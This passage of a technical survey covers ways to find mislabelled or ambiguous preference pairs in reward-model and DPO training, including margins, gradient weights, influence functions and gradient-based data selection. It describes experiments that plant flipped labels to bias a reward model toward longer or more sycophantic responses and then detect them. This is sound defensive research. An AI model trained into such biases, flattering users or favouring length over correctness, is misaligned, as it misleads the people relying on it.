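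## The margin and gradient of each pair as warning signs, since 2024

The simplest warning sign for a labelled pair is its margin, which is near zero when a trained model scores the two responses about equally and negative when it scores the rejected response higher. DPO training provides a second sign, the pair's gradient, which determines how the pair changes the language model's weights.

### Sorting pairs by margin

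In January 2024, *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) reported that most preference pairs are weak, since both responses usually come from the same model. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Modeling Requires Automatic Adjustment Based on Data Quality*, measured this strength. They trained ten 7-billion-parameter reward models on the same pairs in different random orders, and defined a pair's preference strength as its average margin. Three pairs from Anthropic's data illustrate the range:

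| Request | Chosen response | Rejected response | Preference strength | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How to study efficiently for a test | "That's a tough one." | A paragraph of advice | −5.86 | 0.75 |
| Help with an outdoor running routine | Asks what kind of running | Asks what kind of program | 0.0027 | 0.22 |
| A singer's home address | Refuses | Gives an address | 9.16 | 0.99 |

The researchers call these preferences incorrect, ambiguous and strong. The ten models agreed most closely on the ambiguous pair, and across the whole dataset they disagreed most at the two extremes. A filter like UPO's, which favours pairs with little disagreement, would therefore rank the running question above the refusal.

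About 25% of the training pairs in Anthropic's data had a negative strength, as did about 15% in OpenAI's summarization data. The ten models had trained on these labels and still ranked the responses the other way. To check whether the models or the labels were right, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4 relabel pairs that the reward models had not trained on. They sorted these pairs by strength into groups of 500. The original labels matched GPT-4's on 16.4% of pairs in the lowest group, 54.4% in the group nearest zero and 95.6% in the highest. GPT-4 may share some biases with reward models, so part of this agreement could be spurious. *PORT* (2026) found that a reward model ordered responses correctly in 82.8% of pairs with well-separated rewards and 59.4% of pairs with overlapping rewards.

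Wang and colleagues then divided Anthropic's data into tenths by preference strength and trained a new reward model on each. The models trained on the weakest two tenths did worse than chance on the validation set, and those trained on the next two were right about half the time. The other six models were all useful, though the one trained on the strongest tenth overfitted and was not the best. When the researchers reversed the labels in the weakest 20%, those pairs became about as useful as normal data.

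The bottom pairs therefore contain a consistent pattern that contradicts the rest of the data. Wrong labels would produce such a pattern, but so would a minority of labellers with different tastes or the mix of helpfulness and harmlessness labels in Anthropic's data.

Other projects use the training loss, which for a single pair contains the same information as the margin. *Two Minds Better Than One* (2025) found that the half of Anthropic's pairs with the lowest loss trained better reward models than the half with the highest loss. It defines ambiguous pairs as the half whose loss varied most. A pair whose margin stays at zero has a constant loss of 0.69, so this definition could miss the pairs that Wang and colleagues call ambiguous.

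### The DPO gradient for one pair

The DPO loss for a single pair is $\ell = -\log\sigma(m)$, where $m$ is the margin, already scaled by $\beta$. The slope of $\log\sigma(m)$ is $1-\sigma(m)$, which equals $\sigma(-m)$, so

$$\frac{d\ell}{dm} = -\sigma(-m)$$

The margin depends on the weights $\theta$ only through the two log-probabilities, because the reference model is frozen:

$$\nabla_\theta m = \beta\,\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x) - \nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big]$$

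Multiplying the two gives the gradient of the loss:

$$\nabla_\theta \ell = -\beta\;\underbrace{\sigma(-m)}_{\text{weight}}\;\underbrace{\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x) - \nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big]}_{\text{direction}}$$

Training moves the model's parameters against the gradient, which makes the chosen response more likely relative to the rejected one. The weight $\sigma(-m)$ is 0.05 at a margin of 3, 0.50 at a margin of 0 and 0.95 at a margin of −3. Rafailov and colleagues found that training without this weight could make the language model degenerate.

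At the start of training, the model is identical to the reference model. As *Smaller Models, Better Rejects* (2026) notes, every pair then has a margin of zero and a weight of one half, so the weights contain no information about the labels. As the model learns, the margin of a correctly labeled pair with a clear winner might grow to 3, which lowers its weight to 0.05. If a similar pair is mislabeled, what the model learns from the correct labels can push its margin to −3, which raises its weight to 0.95, about 20 times that of the correctly labeled pair.

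Suppose, by contrast, that a dataset contains many similar ambiguous pairs, half labelled each way. At a margin of zero, each label has a weight of 0.50 and the opposing updates cancel on average, so the margin and the weight stay near those values throughout training. Each label still moves the model, which adds noise but no useful information.

The weight on a contradicted label approaches 1 as the contradiction grows. Fujisawa, Adachi and Osborne (2025), in *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment*, prove that a flipped label's influence on training does not fall to zero in DPO or in four of its variants, including some designed for noisy labels. Their loss, Hölder-DPO, multiplies the weight by $\sigma(m)^\gamma$, with $\gamma > 0$, so that the influence does fall to zero. They look for wrong labels among the pairs with the lowest margins, and so the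 lowest $\sigma(m)$. Their theory assumes that a correct model would give flipped labels a probability close to zero. That is reasonable for pairs with a clear winner, but for a near tie the probability is about 0.50 whichever response is labeled as preferred.

A large weight also doesn't guarantee that training will make the model's ranking match the label. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) followed three models of up to 7 billion parameters through DPO training on Anthropic's data. Before the models began to overfit, training rarely changed how they ranked the two responses, and mostly widened the margins of pairs already in the right order. A ranking that contradicts the label may therefore be left over from the original model, and is weak evidence against the label.

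### Why the size of the gradient is misleading

A developer could try to find suspicious pairs by computing the length, or norm, of each pair's gradient:

$$\|\nabla_\theta \ell\| = \beta\,\sigma(-m)\,\big\|\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x) - \nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big\|$$

Only the factor $\sigma(-m)$ depends on whether the model agrees with the label. The last factor depends on the texts. The log-probability of a response is a sum over its tokens, so longer responses tend to have larger gradients. If two responses begin with the same words, the terms for those words cancel.

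As a rough illustration, suppose that every token's gradient has length 1 and that these gradients point in unrelated directions. If two responses of 400 tokens each are entirely different, the difference between their gradients has length $\sqrt{800}$, or about 28. If they differ only in their last 10 tokens, the length is $\sqrt{20}$, or about 4.5. Leaving out $\beta$, an ambiguous pair with entirely different responses has a gradient norm of 0.50 × 28 = 14, while a mislabeled pair with a margin of −3 that differs only in the last 10 tokens has a norm of 0.95 × 4.5 = 4.3. Sorting by gradient norm would therefore rank the harmless ambiguous pair above the mislabeled one.

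If the two responses in a pair are identical, the gradient is zero, so a search for large gradients would never find the pair. Such pairs occur, for example, in Light-R1, a public set of mathematics preferences.

### A gradient norm that ignores the label

Grünefeld, Frellsen and Hardmeier (2026), in *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms*, use a different gradient to estimate uncertainty. They differentiate the model's predicted probability $p$ instead of its loss, so the calculation needs no label. If the weights have covariance $\Sigma$, a small change in the weights changes $p$ approximately linearly, and the variance of the prediction is

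$$\mathrm{Var}(p) \approx (\nabla_\theta p)^{\top}\,\Sigma\,(\nabla_\theta p)$$

This has the same form as the Gaussian approximation for a linear head. Computing $\Sigma$ for a whole language model is impractical, so the method replaces it with the identity matrix. Epistemic uncertainty is then the squared norm $\|\nabla_\theta p\|^2$, and aleatoric uncertainty is $p(1-p)$. One forward and backward pass gives both.

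Using the identity matrix for $\Sigma$ means treating every weight as equally uncertain, whatever the training data contain. Grünefeld and colleagues argue that this is often better than estimating $\Sigma$ from other data, since the training data of most language models are unavailable. In a test with a small text classifier, the ranking of examples under the identity had a rank correlation of 0.979 with the ranking from the full calculation, compared with 0.920 to 0.962 for estimates of $\Sigma$ from a single subject area. Their argument is weaker for preference tuning, because a developer cleaning a preference dataset has that dataset.

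The main experiments cover small synthetic problems and question answering. On the synthetic classification problems, the epistemic estimates had rank correlations of 0.44 to 0.99 with reference calculations that required much more computation. The researchers then used four language models to test how well uncertainty separated correct answers from incorrect ones, measured by AUROC.

| Method | TriviaQA (facts) | TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) |
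|---|---|---|
| Epistemic estimate | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| Aleatoric estimate | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Both combined | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.69 | 0.55 |

The researchers say the results vary too much between models and runs to judge individual answers reliably. A classifier trained on the estimates from three of the models did no better than chance on the fourth. For whole answers, the method averages the gradients of the token probabilities. If those gradients point in unrelated directions, the squared norm of their average is inversely proportional to the answer's length, so long answers can look more certain simply because they are long.

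None of these experiments used preference pairs, but the formula allows a prediction about them. With $p = \sigma(m)$, the gradient of the prediction is $p(1-p)\nabla_\theta m$. Its squared norm is about 31 times as large at a margin of 0 as at a margin of 3 or −3, if $\nabla_\theta m$ has the same norm in both cases. The method would therefore tend to flag near ties, and it would give a pair the same score whether its label was right or wrong.

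### Gradient utility

Wu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Preferences Are Created Equal*, use gradients to choose pairs that are worth training on. Their method, SAGE, is built on noise-contrastive alignment (NCA), a relative of DPO that evaluates each response separately. Let $r$ be the implicit reward of a response, $\beta\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$. The model's confidence $p$ is $\sigma(r)$ for the chosen response and $\sigma(-r)$ for the rejected one. SAGE combines the size of the gradient, $g = 1-p$, with the curvature of the loss, $c = p(1-p)$:

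$$s = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{\text{both responses}}\frac{g^2}{c+\epsilon}$$

Here $L$ is the total number of tokens in the two responses and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The formula is based on Newton's method, in which $g^2/c$ is proportional to the improvement expected from one ideal step.

If $\epsilon$ is negligible, each term simplifies to $(1-p)/p$. For the chosen response this equals $e^{-r}$, which is 0.05 at a reward of 3, 1 at a reward of 0 and 20 at a reward of −3, so the score is largest where the model is confidently wrong.

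Wu and colleagues describe the curvature term as a way to remove uncertain pairs, which have a confidence near 0.50 and can make training unstable. But each term falls steadily as confidence rises, for any value of $\epsilon$, so a response with a confidence of 0.50 always gets a higher value than one the model has already learned. If the ranking uses only one response's term, dividing by the curvature gives the same order as sorting by the loss. The division affects the ranking only when SAGE adds the two terms, because it gives more weight to one badly misjudged response than to two slightly misjudged ones.

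The experiments used 4,134 pairs of solutions to mathematics problems, each with a correct chosen solution and an incorrect rejected one. An AI judge first sorted the pairs by difficulty. SAGE started with mostly easy pairs and gradually added harder ones, while the share of pairs it kept fell from 100% to 40%. These are the average accuracies on eight mathematics benchmarks:

| Model | Before tuning | All pairs | Random subset | SAGE |
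|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | 35.5% | 36.0% | 35.4% | 37.5% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 45.1% | 46.0% | 43.9% | 47.7% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 55.1% | 56.6% | 54.0% | 59.0% |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | 69.8% | 70.8% | 70.0% | 71.8% |

The first version of the paper labelled the two middle columns as DPO, while the current version gives the same figures for NCA. Most results come from single runs. For the smallest model, five runs gave averages of 37.3% for SAGE and 36.1% for training on all pairs, a statistically significant difference. The 7-billion-parameter model's gain over training on all pairs falls from 2.4 points to about 0.9 without two benchmarks that have only 30 and 40 problems.

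On the smallest model, choosing pairs by gradient size alone gave an average of 35.7%, slightly worse than using all pairs. Removing the curvature term from SAGE reduced accuracy by 1.0 to 2.9 points on four benchmarks, and removing the gradient term reduced it by 0.8 to 2.3. Wu and colleagues also measured curvature directly and found that the gradient jumped suddenly in 21% of training steps containing pairs from the top quarter by curvature, compared with 5% of steps containing the low-curvature pairs that SAGE kept.

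The ranking of pairs shifted between checkpoints at steps 50, 150 and 250. The formula makes this unavoidable. Before training, every reward is zero and every confidence is 0.50, so the scores differ only in the length $L$, and the shortest pairs rank first. During training, a pair's score falls if the model learns to agree with its label and rises if training on other pairs makes the model disagree with it. SAGE therefore recalculates the scores as training proceeds. Recalculating every 25 steps worked best, though longer and shorter intervals were only slightly worse.

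### Hard pairs and wrong labels

The solutions in the SAGE experiments had checkable answers, so when the model's confident preference contradicted a label, the model was nearly always wrong, and correcting its largest errors was valuable. In ordinary preference data, the label may be wrong instead.

In *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) recommend leaving out the pairs that the model gets most wrong, the opposite of what SAGE recommends. They split a dataset in half, trained a model with DPO on each half and measured its loss on the other half. They did this three times, so each pair had three losses from models that had not trained on it. Four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters all did better when trained on only the easiest 50% of UltraFeedback, or the easiest 60% of a smaller, more carefully curated dataset, than on all the pairs.

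The researchers reversed the labels on the hardest 40% of the curated dataset to test whether the hard pairs were mislabelled, but performance did not recover. This rules out most of those labels being wrong, but a large minority could have been. If 30% were wrong, reversing every label would have left 70% wrong. Wang and colleagues got the opposite result when they reversed the labels on the bottom 20% of Anthropic's data, probably because they chose a smaller group from a noisier dataset.

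The effect of model size is better evidence that many of the pairs were hard rather than mislabeled. The best share of the curated data to train on rose from 64% for a model with 3 billion parameters to 81% for one with 14 billion. A wrong label does not become correct when the model grows, so some of the additional pairs were probably useful examples that the small model couldn't learn. However, a larger model might also tolerate more noise. Gao and colleagues also found that models learn pairs in much the same order from run to run, but this doesn't show whether the pairs learned late are hard or mislabeled, since a model would learn a wrong label late every time.

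Difficulty and error can also occur together. *TUR-DPO* (2026) notes that an AI judge may be more likely to mislabel hard pairs.

Even a model that knows the true margin cannot reliably recognise a reversed label. Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, consider a pair with a true margin of $d$ and a single label that is equally likely to be faithful or reversed. The best rule is to call the label reversed if it contradicts the margin. A faithful label contradicts the margin with probability $\sigma(-|d|)$, because people sometimes choose the lower-scoring response, and a reversed label agrees with it equally often. The lowest possible error rate is therefore

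$$\frac{1}{1+e^{|d|}}$$

Even the best rule for finding reversed labels would misjudge 50% of ties, 27% of pairs with a margin of 1 and 5% of pairs with a margin of 3. In a dataset of 60,000 pairs, all with a margin of 3, that is about 2,800 labels. Luo and colleagues prove that finding every reversed label requires margins on the order of the logarithm of the number of pairs, which is 11 for 60,000 pairs.

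Reversed labels are usually a minority. If 10% of labels are reversed and the model's margins are correct, Bayes' rule gives the following probabilities:

| Margin of the labelled choice | Gradient weight | Chance that the label is reversed |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.6% |
| 0 | 0.50 | 10% |
| −1 | 0.73 | 23% |
| −3 | 0.95 | 69% |
| −6 | 1.00 | 98% |

The labels with the most influence on training are therefore the most likely to be wrong if the model is right about the responses, but the most useful for correcting the model if it is wrong about them. For example, a model that has learned to favour long answers may give a margin of −3 to a pair in which the labeller preferred a short, correct answer. A labeller's misclick on another pair can produce the same margin and the same weight. A developer needs information from outside the pair to tell these cases apart, such as a second label,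 or trusted pairs whose gradients can be compared with that pair's gradient.

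## Influence functions applied to preference labels, since 2025

A pair's gradient shows how training on the pair would change the model, but not whether the change would be an improvement. Influence functions compare this gradient with that of a validation set of pairs whose labels the developer trusts. The resulting influence score estimates whether the validation loss would fall if the pair counted for less in training.

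Statisticians developed influence functions in the 1970s to study how single data points affect a fitted model. Grosse, Bae and colleagues scaled them up to language models with up to 52 billion parameters in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023). Researchers then applied them to preference labels in 2025.

### Deriving the score

Suppose training has found the weights that minimise the average loss $L$ over $n$ pairs. Now give pair $i$ a small extra weight $\varepsilon$, so that training minimises $L(\theta) + \varepsilon\,\ell_i(\theta)$, where $\ell_i$ is the loss of that pair. At the new minimum $\theta_\varepsilon$, the slope is zero:

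$$\nabla L(\theta_\varepsilon) + \varepsilon\,\nabla \ell_i(\theta_\varepsilon) = 0$$

Differentiating with respect to $\varepsilon$ and setting $\varepsilon$ to zero gives

$$H\,\frac{d\theta}{d\varepsilon} + g_i = 0, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{d\theta}{d\varepsilon} = -H^{-1}g_i$$

Here $g_i$ is the gradient of the pair's loss and $H$ is the Hessian of the training loss. By the chain rule, the effect on the validation loss is

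$$\mathcal{I}_i = \frac{dL_{\text{val}}}{d\varepsilon} = -\,g_{\text{val}}^{\top}\,H^{-1}\,g_i$$

where $g_{\text{val}}$ is the gradient of the validation loss. The Hessian describes how firmly the training data hold each weight in place, so its inverse magnifies changes to weights that the data hold loosely. A positive score means that the pair raises the validation loss. Removing the pair corresponds to $\varepsilon = -1/n$ and changes the validation loss by about $-\mathcal{I}_i/n$. Some papers use the opposite sign.

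Take a reward model with two weights, one for correctness and one for length. Let $g_{\text{val}} = (-0.2,\ 0.4)$, which means that the validation loss would fall if the correctness weight rose or the length weight fell. If the Hessian has 1 and 0.25 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, its inverse has 1 and 4. For a pair with gradient $(0.5,\ -0.5)$, the score is

$$-\big[(-0.2)(1)(0.5) + (0.4)(4)(-0.5)\big] = 0.9$$

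| Chosen response | Gradient | Score without the Hessian | Influence score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less correct and longer | (0.5, −0.5) | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| More correct and shorter | (−0.5, 0.5) | −0.3 | −0.9 |
| Much more correct, slightly longer | (−1, −0.25) | −0.1 | 0.2 |

The label in the last row is presumably correct, but the pair has a harmful influence. It moves the correctness weight in the right direction and the length weight in the wrong direction, and the length weight moves more easily. Ignoring the Hessian would make the pair look helpful.

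### Avoiding a matrix with 1.8 quadrillion entries

In *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, Min, Lee and colleagues (2025) applied this score to a reward model based on Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters. They trained only LoRA adapters, which had 42 million weights. Computing the score directly would still require storing and inverting a Hessian with 42 million rows and columns. Its roughly 1.8 quadrillion entries would take up 7 petabytes at four bytes each.

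Their solution relies on DataInf (Kwon, Wu and colleagues, 2023), which first replaces the Hessian with the average of $g_k g_k^{\top}$ over the training pairs. The two matrices agree on average if the labels follow the model's predicted probabilities, but wrong labels violate this condition. With a linear reward head, a pair with a margin of −3 contributes about 20 times as much to the replacement as to the real Hessian. A large group of similar errors can therefore make their shared gradient direction look well determined by the data, which lowers the scores of those errors.

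The replacement has no inverse when there are more weights than pairs, so DataInf adds a small constant $\lambda$ to the diagonal. It then averages the inverses of the individual terms instead of inverting their average:

$$\Big(\frac1n\sum_k g_kg_k^{\top} + \lambda I\Big)^{-1} \approx\; \frac1n\sum_k\big(g_kg_k^{\top}+\lambda I\big)^{-1} = \frac{1}{n\lambda}\sum_k\Big(I - \frac{g_kg_k^{\top}}{\lambda+g_k^{\top}g_k}\Big)$$

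The last step uses the Sherman-Morrison formula, which gives an exact inverse for each term. Substituting the result into the influence score leaves only dot products between gradients:

$$\mathcal{I}_i \approx -\frac1\lambda\Big[\,g_{\text{val}}^{\top}g_i - \frac1n\sum_k\frac{(g_{\text{val}}^{\top}g_k)(g_k^{\top}g_i)}{\lambda+g_k^{\top}g_k}\Big]$$

In practice, DataInf does this separately for each layer and adds the results.

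DataInf averages inverses instead of inverting the average, and the two results can differ greatly. Suppose every gradient has a norm of 1, $\lambda$ is 0.01, and 10% of each squared norm lies along one shared direction. The exact inverse shrinks movement in that direction 11-fold compared with a direction that no gradient uses, while DataInf shrinks it by only about 10%. DataInf's scores can therefore be close to those from plain gradient similarity.

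Kwon and colleagues proved a worst-case error bound for DataInf that grows with the square of the number of weights in a layer. On a smaller language model, with adapters of rank 1, 2 and 4, DataInf matched exact influence scores better than two alternatives, but the match generally worsened as the rank rose. Min and colleagues used rank 16 on a much larger model, where exact scores are infeasible to compute.

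Storage is also a problem, because each gradient takes 160 MB and 100,000 of them would need 15.6 TB. Min and colleagues compress each gradient to 256 KB by shuffling its 42 million entries into a fixed random order, multiplying each by a random sign, dividing them into 65,536 equal bins and summing each bin. The dot product of two compressed gradients equals the original dot product plus cross terms, which tend to cancel because their signs are random. For two gradients of norm 1, the typical error is about $1/\sqrt{65{,}536}$, or 0.004.

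For 100,000 pairs, compression took 11.1 hours and the influence calculation another 92 seconds, compared with 28.8 hours for DataInf without compression. Detection accuracy was almost the same. A developer can also keep the compressed training gradients and test them against a new validation set with little extra computation.

### Detecting planted biases

To test the scores, Min and colleagues planted two biases in Anthropic's helpfulness data, each in a training set of 15,000 pairs. For length bias, they took a random 20% of the pairs and marked the longer response as chosen, which reversed 6.56% of all labels. For sycophancy bias, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro rated how much each response flattered or agreed with the user, on a scale from 1 to 5. The researchers then reversed the labels of the 4.17% of pairs in which the chosen response was less sycophantic by under 1.5 points.

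Each experiment had a validation set designed to expose the bias. The length experiment used 2,629 pairs in which the chosen response was shorter, and the sycophancy experiment used 171 pairs in which the chosen response was less sycophantic.

The researchers compared influence scores with four other signals from the reward model. Confidence is the probability the model gives to the label, and entropy is highest when that probability is 0.50. The two distance methods measure how far the model's internal representation of a pair is from its representations of the validation pairs. The table also gives average precision, which is roughly the share of flagged labels that are planted errors, averaged over different cut-offs.

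| Method | Length: AUROC | Length: average precision | Sycophancy: AUROC | Sycophancy: average precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Influence | 0.800 | 0.237 | 0.711 | 0.121 |
| Confidence | 0.616 | 0.094 | 0.585 | 0.064 |
| Entropy | 0.589 | 0.079 | 0.533 | 0.045 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.576 | 0.082 | 0.560 | 0.052 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.582 | 0.083 | 0.533 | 0.047 |
| Guessing | 0.50 | 0.066 | 0.50 | 0.042 |

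Influence scores were clearly the best of these methods, but a threshold low enough to catch 80% of the length errors would also flag 34% of the other pairs. About 790 of the 5,500 flagged pairs, or one in seven, would be planted errors. Some of the other flagged labels may be mistakes that were already in the data.

The comparison also favours influence scores in two ways. The confidence baseline comes from a model that had trained on the wrong labels for four epochs, so predictions for held-out pairs would have been a stronger baseline. In the validation set for length, every chosen response is the shorter one, which is a strong hint. A rule that flags every pair with a longer chosen response would catch all the planted errors and have an AUROC of roughly 0.64 to 0.68, given how common such pairs are in the data. This rule would beat all four baselines but not the influence scores, so the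 scores must contain information beyond length.

GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro also served as AI judges. At the same false-alarm rate, influence scores detected 5.3% more of the length errors and 14.8% more of the sycophancy errors than GPT-4o did. Both judges are 2024 models, so the comparison is weak evidence about current ones.

### Checking the original labels

Min and colleagues then computed influence scores for the original data, without planted errors. Four annotators, two of whom co-wrote the paper, judged the 100 pairs scored as most harmful and 100 random ones without seeing the labels.

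| Pairs | Mislabelled | Correct | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length, 100 most harmful | 47 | 38 | 15 |
| Length, 100 random | 13 | 69 | 18 |
| Sycophancy, 100 most harmful | 55 | 36 | 9 |
| Sycophancy, 100 random | 33 | 59 | 8 |

In one flagged pair, the user asks whom to call when locked out of a car. The chosen response recommends an app for getting a jump-start, and the rejected one suggests the manufacturer's roadside assistance number.

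These results support using influence scores to decide which labels to review, but not to reverse labels automatically. Reversing all 100 labels flagged for length would correct 47 but make 38 correct labels wrong. The check covers less than 1% of the 15,000 pairs, and labels further down the ranking are probably correct more often.

Evidence from retraining is weaker. When Min and colleagues reversed as many labels as they had planted to introduce length bias, accuracy rose from 49.9% to 59.4% on validation pairs with a shorter chosen response and fell from 44.9% to 40.8% on the rest. But a model trained on the original labels was right on only 49% of all validation pairs, no better than guessing, so the published figures may contain an error. For sycophancy, reversing 6.26% of labels raised accuracy from 55.6% to 71.9% on pairs with a less sycophantic chosen response and lowered it from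 74% to 68% on pairs with a more sycophantic one. The researchers had also used the 171 pairs in the first group to choose which labels to reverse, so part of the gain could be overfitting.

### Guiding a non-expert labeller

Influence scores can also show a labeller how their priorities differ from an expert's. Min and colleagues simulated this with HelpSteer2, in which people had rated each response for correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. An expert, Alice, and a non-expert, Bob, each prefer the response with the higher weighted sum of these ratings. Alice's weights, in that order, are 1.04, 0.46, 0.47 and −0.33, so she dislikes verbosity. One version of Bob has weights of 1.1, 1, 3.1 and 3, so he values complexity and verbosity far more than correctness.

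The researchers trained a reward model on Bob's 8,218 labeled pairs and used Alice's 432 as the validation set. They split Bob's pairs at the median influence score, then trained a linear classifier to separate the harmful half from the helpful half using the differences in the four ratings. They used the classifier's weights as Bob's new priorities.

Bob's agreement with Alice, averaged over five versions of Bob, started at 73% and improved by 15.8%. Reward model accuracy improved by 2.2%. Using either distance method instead of influence scores made Bob's labels worse. The procedure worked reasonably well with only 50 of Alice's labels, even though Bob and Alice already agreed on at least 46% of the supposedly harmful pairs. The classifier uses only the average difference between the two halves, so it can work despite many individual mistakes.

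Real labellers would be harder to guide. The simulation assumes that Alice and Bob would agree on the ratings for every response, and that Bob can adopt four new numerical weights exactly. A person would more likely look at a few of the most harmful examples and try to work out what they have in common.

### Dependence on the validation data

A validation set can expose only the faults that its labels contradict. When Min and colleagues looked for length bias with validation pairs whose chosen response was longer, the AUROC fell from 0.800 to 0.202, so the planted errors tended to look more helpful than the other labels. The AUROC was 0.620 with concise pairs from HelpSteer2, whose prompts and responses differ from Anthropic's. The amount of validation data mattered less, since results levelled off at about 50 pairs for length bias and 100 for sycophancy.

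Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment*, found that a general validation set can also mislead. They sorted 5,000 UltraFeedback pairs into thirds by their influence on 3,000 other pairs used for validation, ignoring the Hessian, and continued DPO training on each third. Training on the most harmful third increased the loss on separate test pairs, as expected. Training on the most helpful third reduced the loss at first but then increased it, because the model widened the margins of a few pairs at the expense of many others. Only the middle third reduced the loss steadily. The researchers attribute this to overfitting to imperfect validation labels.

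Their work also suggests that influence scores and margins carry some of the same information. On a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, the correlation reached 0.67 between a pair's DPO margin and how helpful its influence was. The influence scores took about ten hours to compute, while the margin and a second proxy took five minutes together. Influence scores probably add most when the validation set targets a particular bias, as in the length experiment, where confidence alone did poorly.

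A developer without trusted labels could use self-influence, the effect of a pair on its own loss. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) recommends inspecting the examples with the strongest self-influence, since a model has to bend most to fit labels that the rest of the data contradict. For a preference pair with margin $m$, the strength is

$$g_i^{\top}H^{-1}g_i = \sigma(-m)^2\;(\nabla m)^{\top}H^{-1}(\nabla m)$$

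The second factor is proportional to the variance of the margin under the Gaussian approximation described earlier. Self-influence is therefore high for pairs that contradict the model, but also for unusual pairs with correct labels.

### When the loss is not well behaved

The derivation assumes that the loss curves upwards in every direction and that training has reached its single minimum. Neural networks generally satisfy neither condition. If the curvature for the length weight in the earlier example were −0.25 instead of 0.25, the inverse would contain −4 and the first pair's score would change from 0.9 to −0.7. DataInf avoids negative curvature because $g_kg_k^{\top}$ never has any, but it describes a different loss surface from the real one.

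Results outside preference data are mixed. In *Detecting labeling bias using influence functions* (2026), the scores identified over 90% of wrong labels on images of handwritten digits, with under 1% false positives, but separated right from wrong labels much less clearly on chest X-rays. *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) reports poor results on three tasks. One explanation it offers is that the Hessian of a LoRA model is nearly zero in most directions. Adding $\lambda$ then makes the inverse almost a multiple of the identity matrix, so the calculation reduces to gradient similarity.

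Fein and Aranguiz-Dias (2025), in *Influence Functions for Preference Dataset Pruning*, tested whether the Hessian $H$ helps with preference pairs. They used about 8,500 pairs of short summaries from OpenAI's summarization data and a 1-billion-parameter reward model. They used conjugate gradients instead of DataInf. This iterative method solves $(H+\lambda I)x = g_{\text{val}}$ by multiplying $H$ by vectors, without storing $H$.

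Removing the most harmful 10% of pairs raised accuracy by 1.5%, which was not statistically significant with 1,000 test pairs. Gradient similarity did about as well as random removal at finding harmful pairs, but it was better than influence scores at finding helpful ones. Removing the 30% it ranked most helpful reduced accuracy to chance, compared with about 56% for influence scores. The researchers suggest that harmful pairs lie where the loss curves sharply, so the Hessian matters more for them. They left out the original posts to save computation, so the reward model could not use them to assess a summary's accuracy.

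### Harmful influence is not ambiguity

Influence scores always favour one of a pair's two possible labels unless the score is exactly zero. Reversing a label changes the gradient from $-\sigma(-m)\nabla m$ to $\sigma(m)\nabla m$. For the same model and Hessian, the score of the reversed label is therefore

$$\mathcal{I}_{\text{reversed}} = -\frac{\sigma(m)}{\sigma(-m)}\,\mathcal{I}_i = -e^{m}\,\mathcal{I}_i$$

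If a pair has a margin of 0 and a score of 0.9, reversing its label changes the score to −0.9. One label for an ambiguous pair therefore gets a harmful score and the other an equally helpful one, even though neither label is wrong. In the earlier example of the gold and silver necklaces, a preference for the 356-word response would tend to get a harmful score with a validation set of concise answers and a helpful score with a set of detailed ones.

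At a margin of −3, reversing a label changes its score from 0.9 to only −0.04. The model already prefers the response that the original label rejected, so correcting the label removes a harmful pair but adds little new information.

A preference pair can have an influence score near zero because its gradient is small or because the validation set is unrelated to it, so such a score doesn't show that the pair is ambiguous. For example, a mislabelled answer about Portuguese tax law may have almost no effect on a validation set of recipes. To look for disagreement, a developer could compute scores against validation sets from several groups of people. If a label helps the model fit one group's preferences but makes it fit another's less well, the two groups may disagree about that pair.

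### Selecting new data with gradients

Other methods use gradients to choose new training data rather than to check existing labels. *Uncertainty and Influence Aware Reward Model Refinement* (Sun, Guo and colleagues, ICLR 2025) introduces UGDA, which selects from the responses a language model generates during reinforcement learning. An ensemble of three reward models with separate LoRA adapters scores each response. UGDA keeps the half whose scores vary most, then the half of those whose gradients best match a validation set. GPT-4 rates the remaining 25% from 1 to 5, and the reward models train on these ratings before a second round of reinforcement learning.

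With a 2-billion-parameter reward model, UGDA reached 69.3% accuracy on helpfulness and 68.5% on harmlessness, compared with 66.4% and 66.1% for a reward model retrained without this selection. Using both filters also gave better language models than using either alone or choosing responses at random.

The size of the gain is uncertain because the validation gradients came from the same test sets used for evaluation. The results also depended on the two cut-offs. In one set of runs, the average helpfulness reward ranged from 0.43 to 0.80 as the cut-offs varied between 0.3 and 0.7. *Learning from the Right Rollouts* (2026) applies a simpler filter during reinforcement learning, discarding responses whose gradients point against the validation gradient.

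*Gradient-Aligned Pair Selection for Personalized Preference Optimization* (Jin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) presented GAP-DPO, which creates preference pairs for imitating a particular user's writing. For each prompt, a language model generates ten candidate texts, and each gets a utility score $q$ from ROUGE, a measure of word overlap with what the user wrote. The aim is to find the pair whose DPO update would most increase expected utility.

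Let $g^+$ and $g^-$ be the gradients of the two texts' log-probabilities. If the model is still close to the one that generated the texts, the estimated gain from an update is the dot product of the utility gradient and the DPO update:

$$\big(q^+g^+ + q^-g^-\big)^{\top}\;\beta\,\sigma(-m)\,\big(g^+-g^-\big)$$

Computing these gradients for every candidate would be expensive. Jin and colleagues assume that $g^+$ and $g^-$ are nearly perpendicular and have the same squared norm $C$, which reduces the expression to

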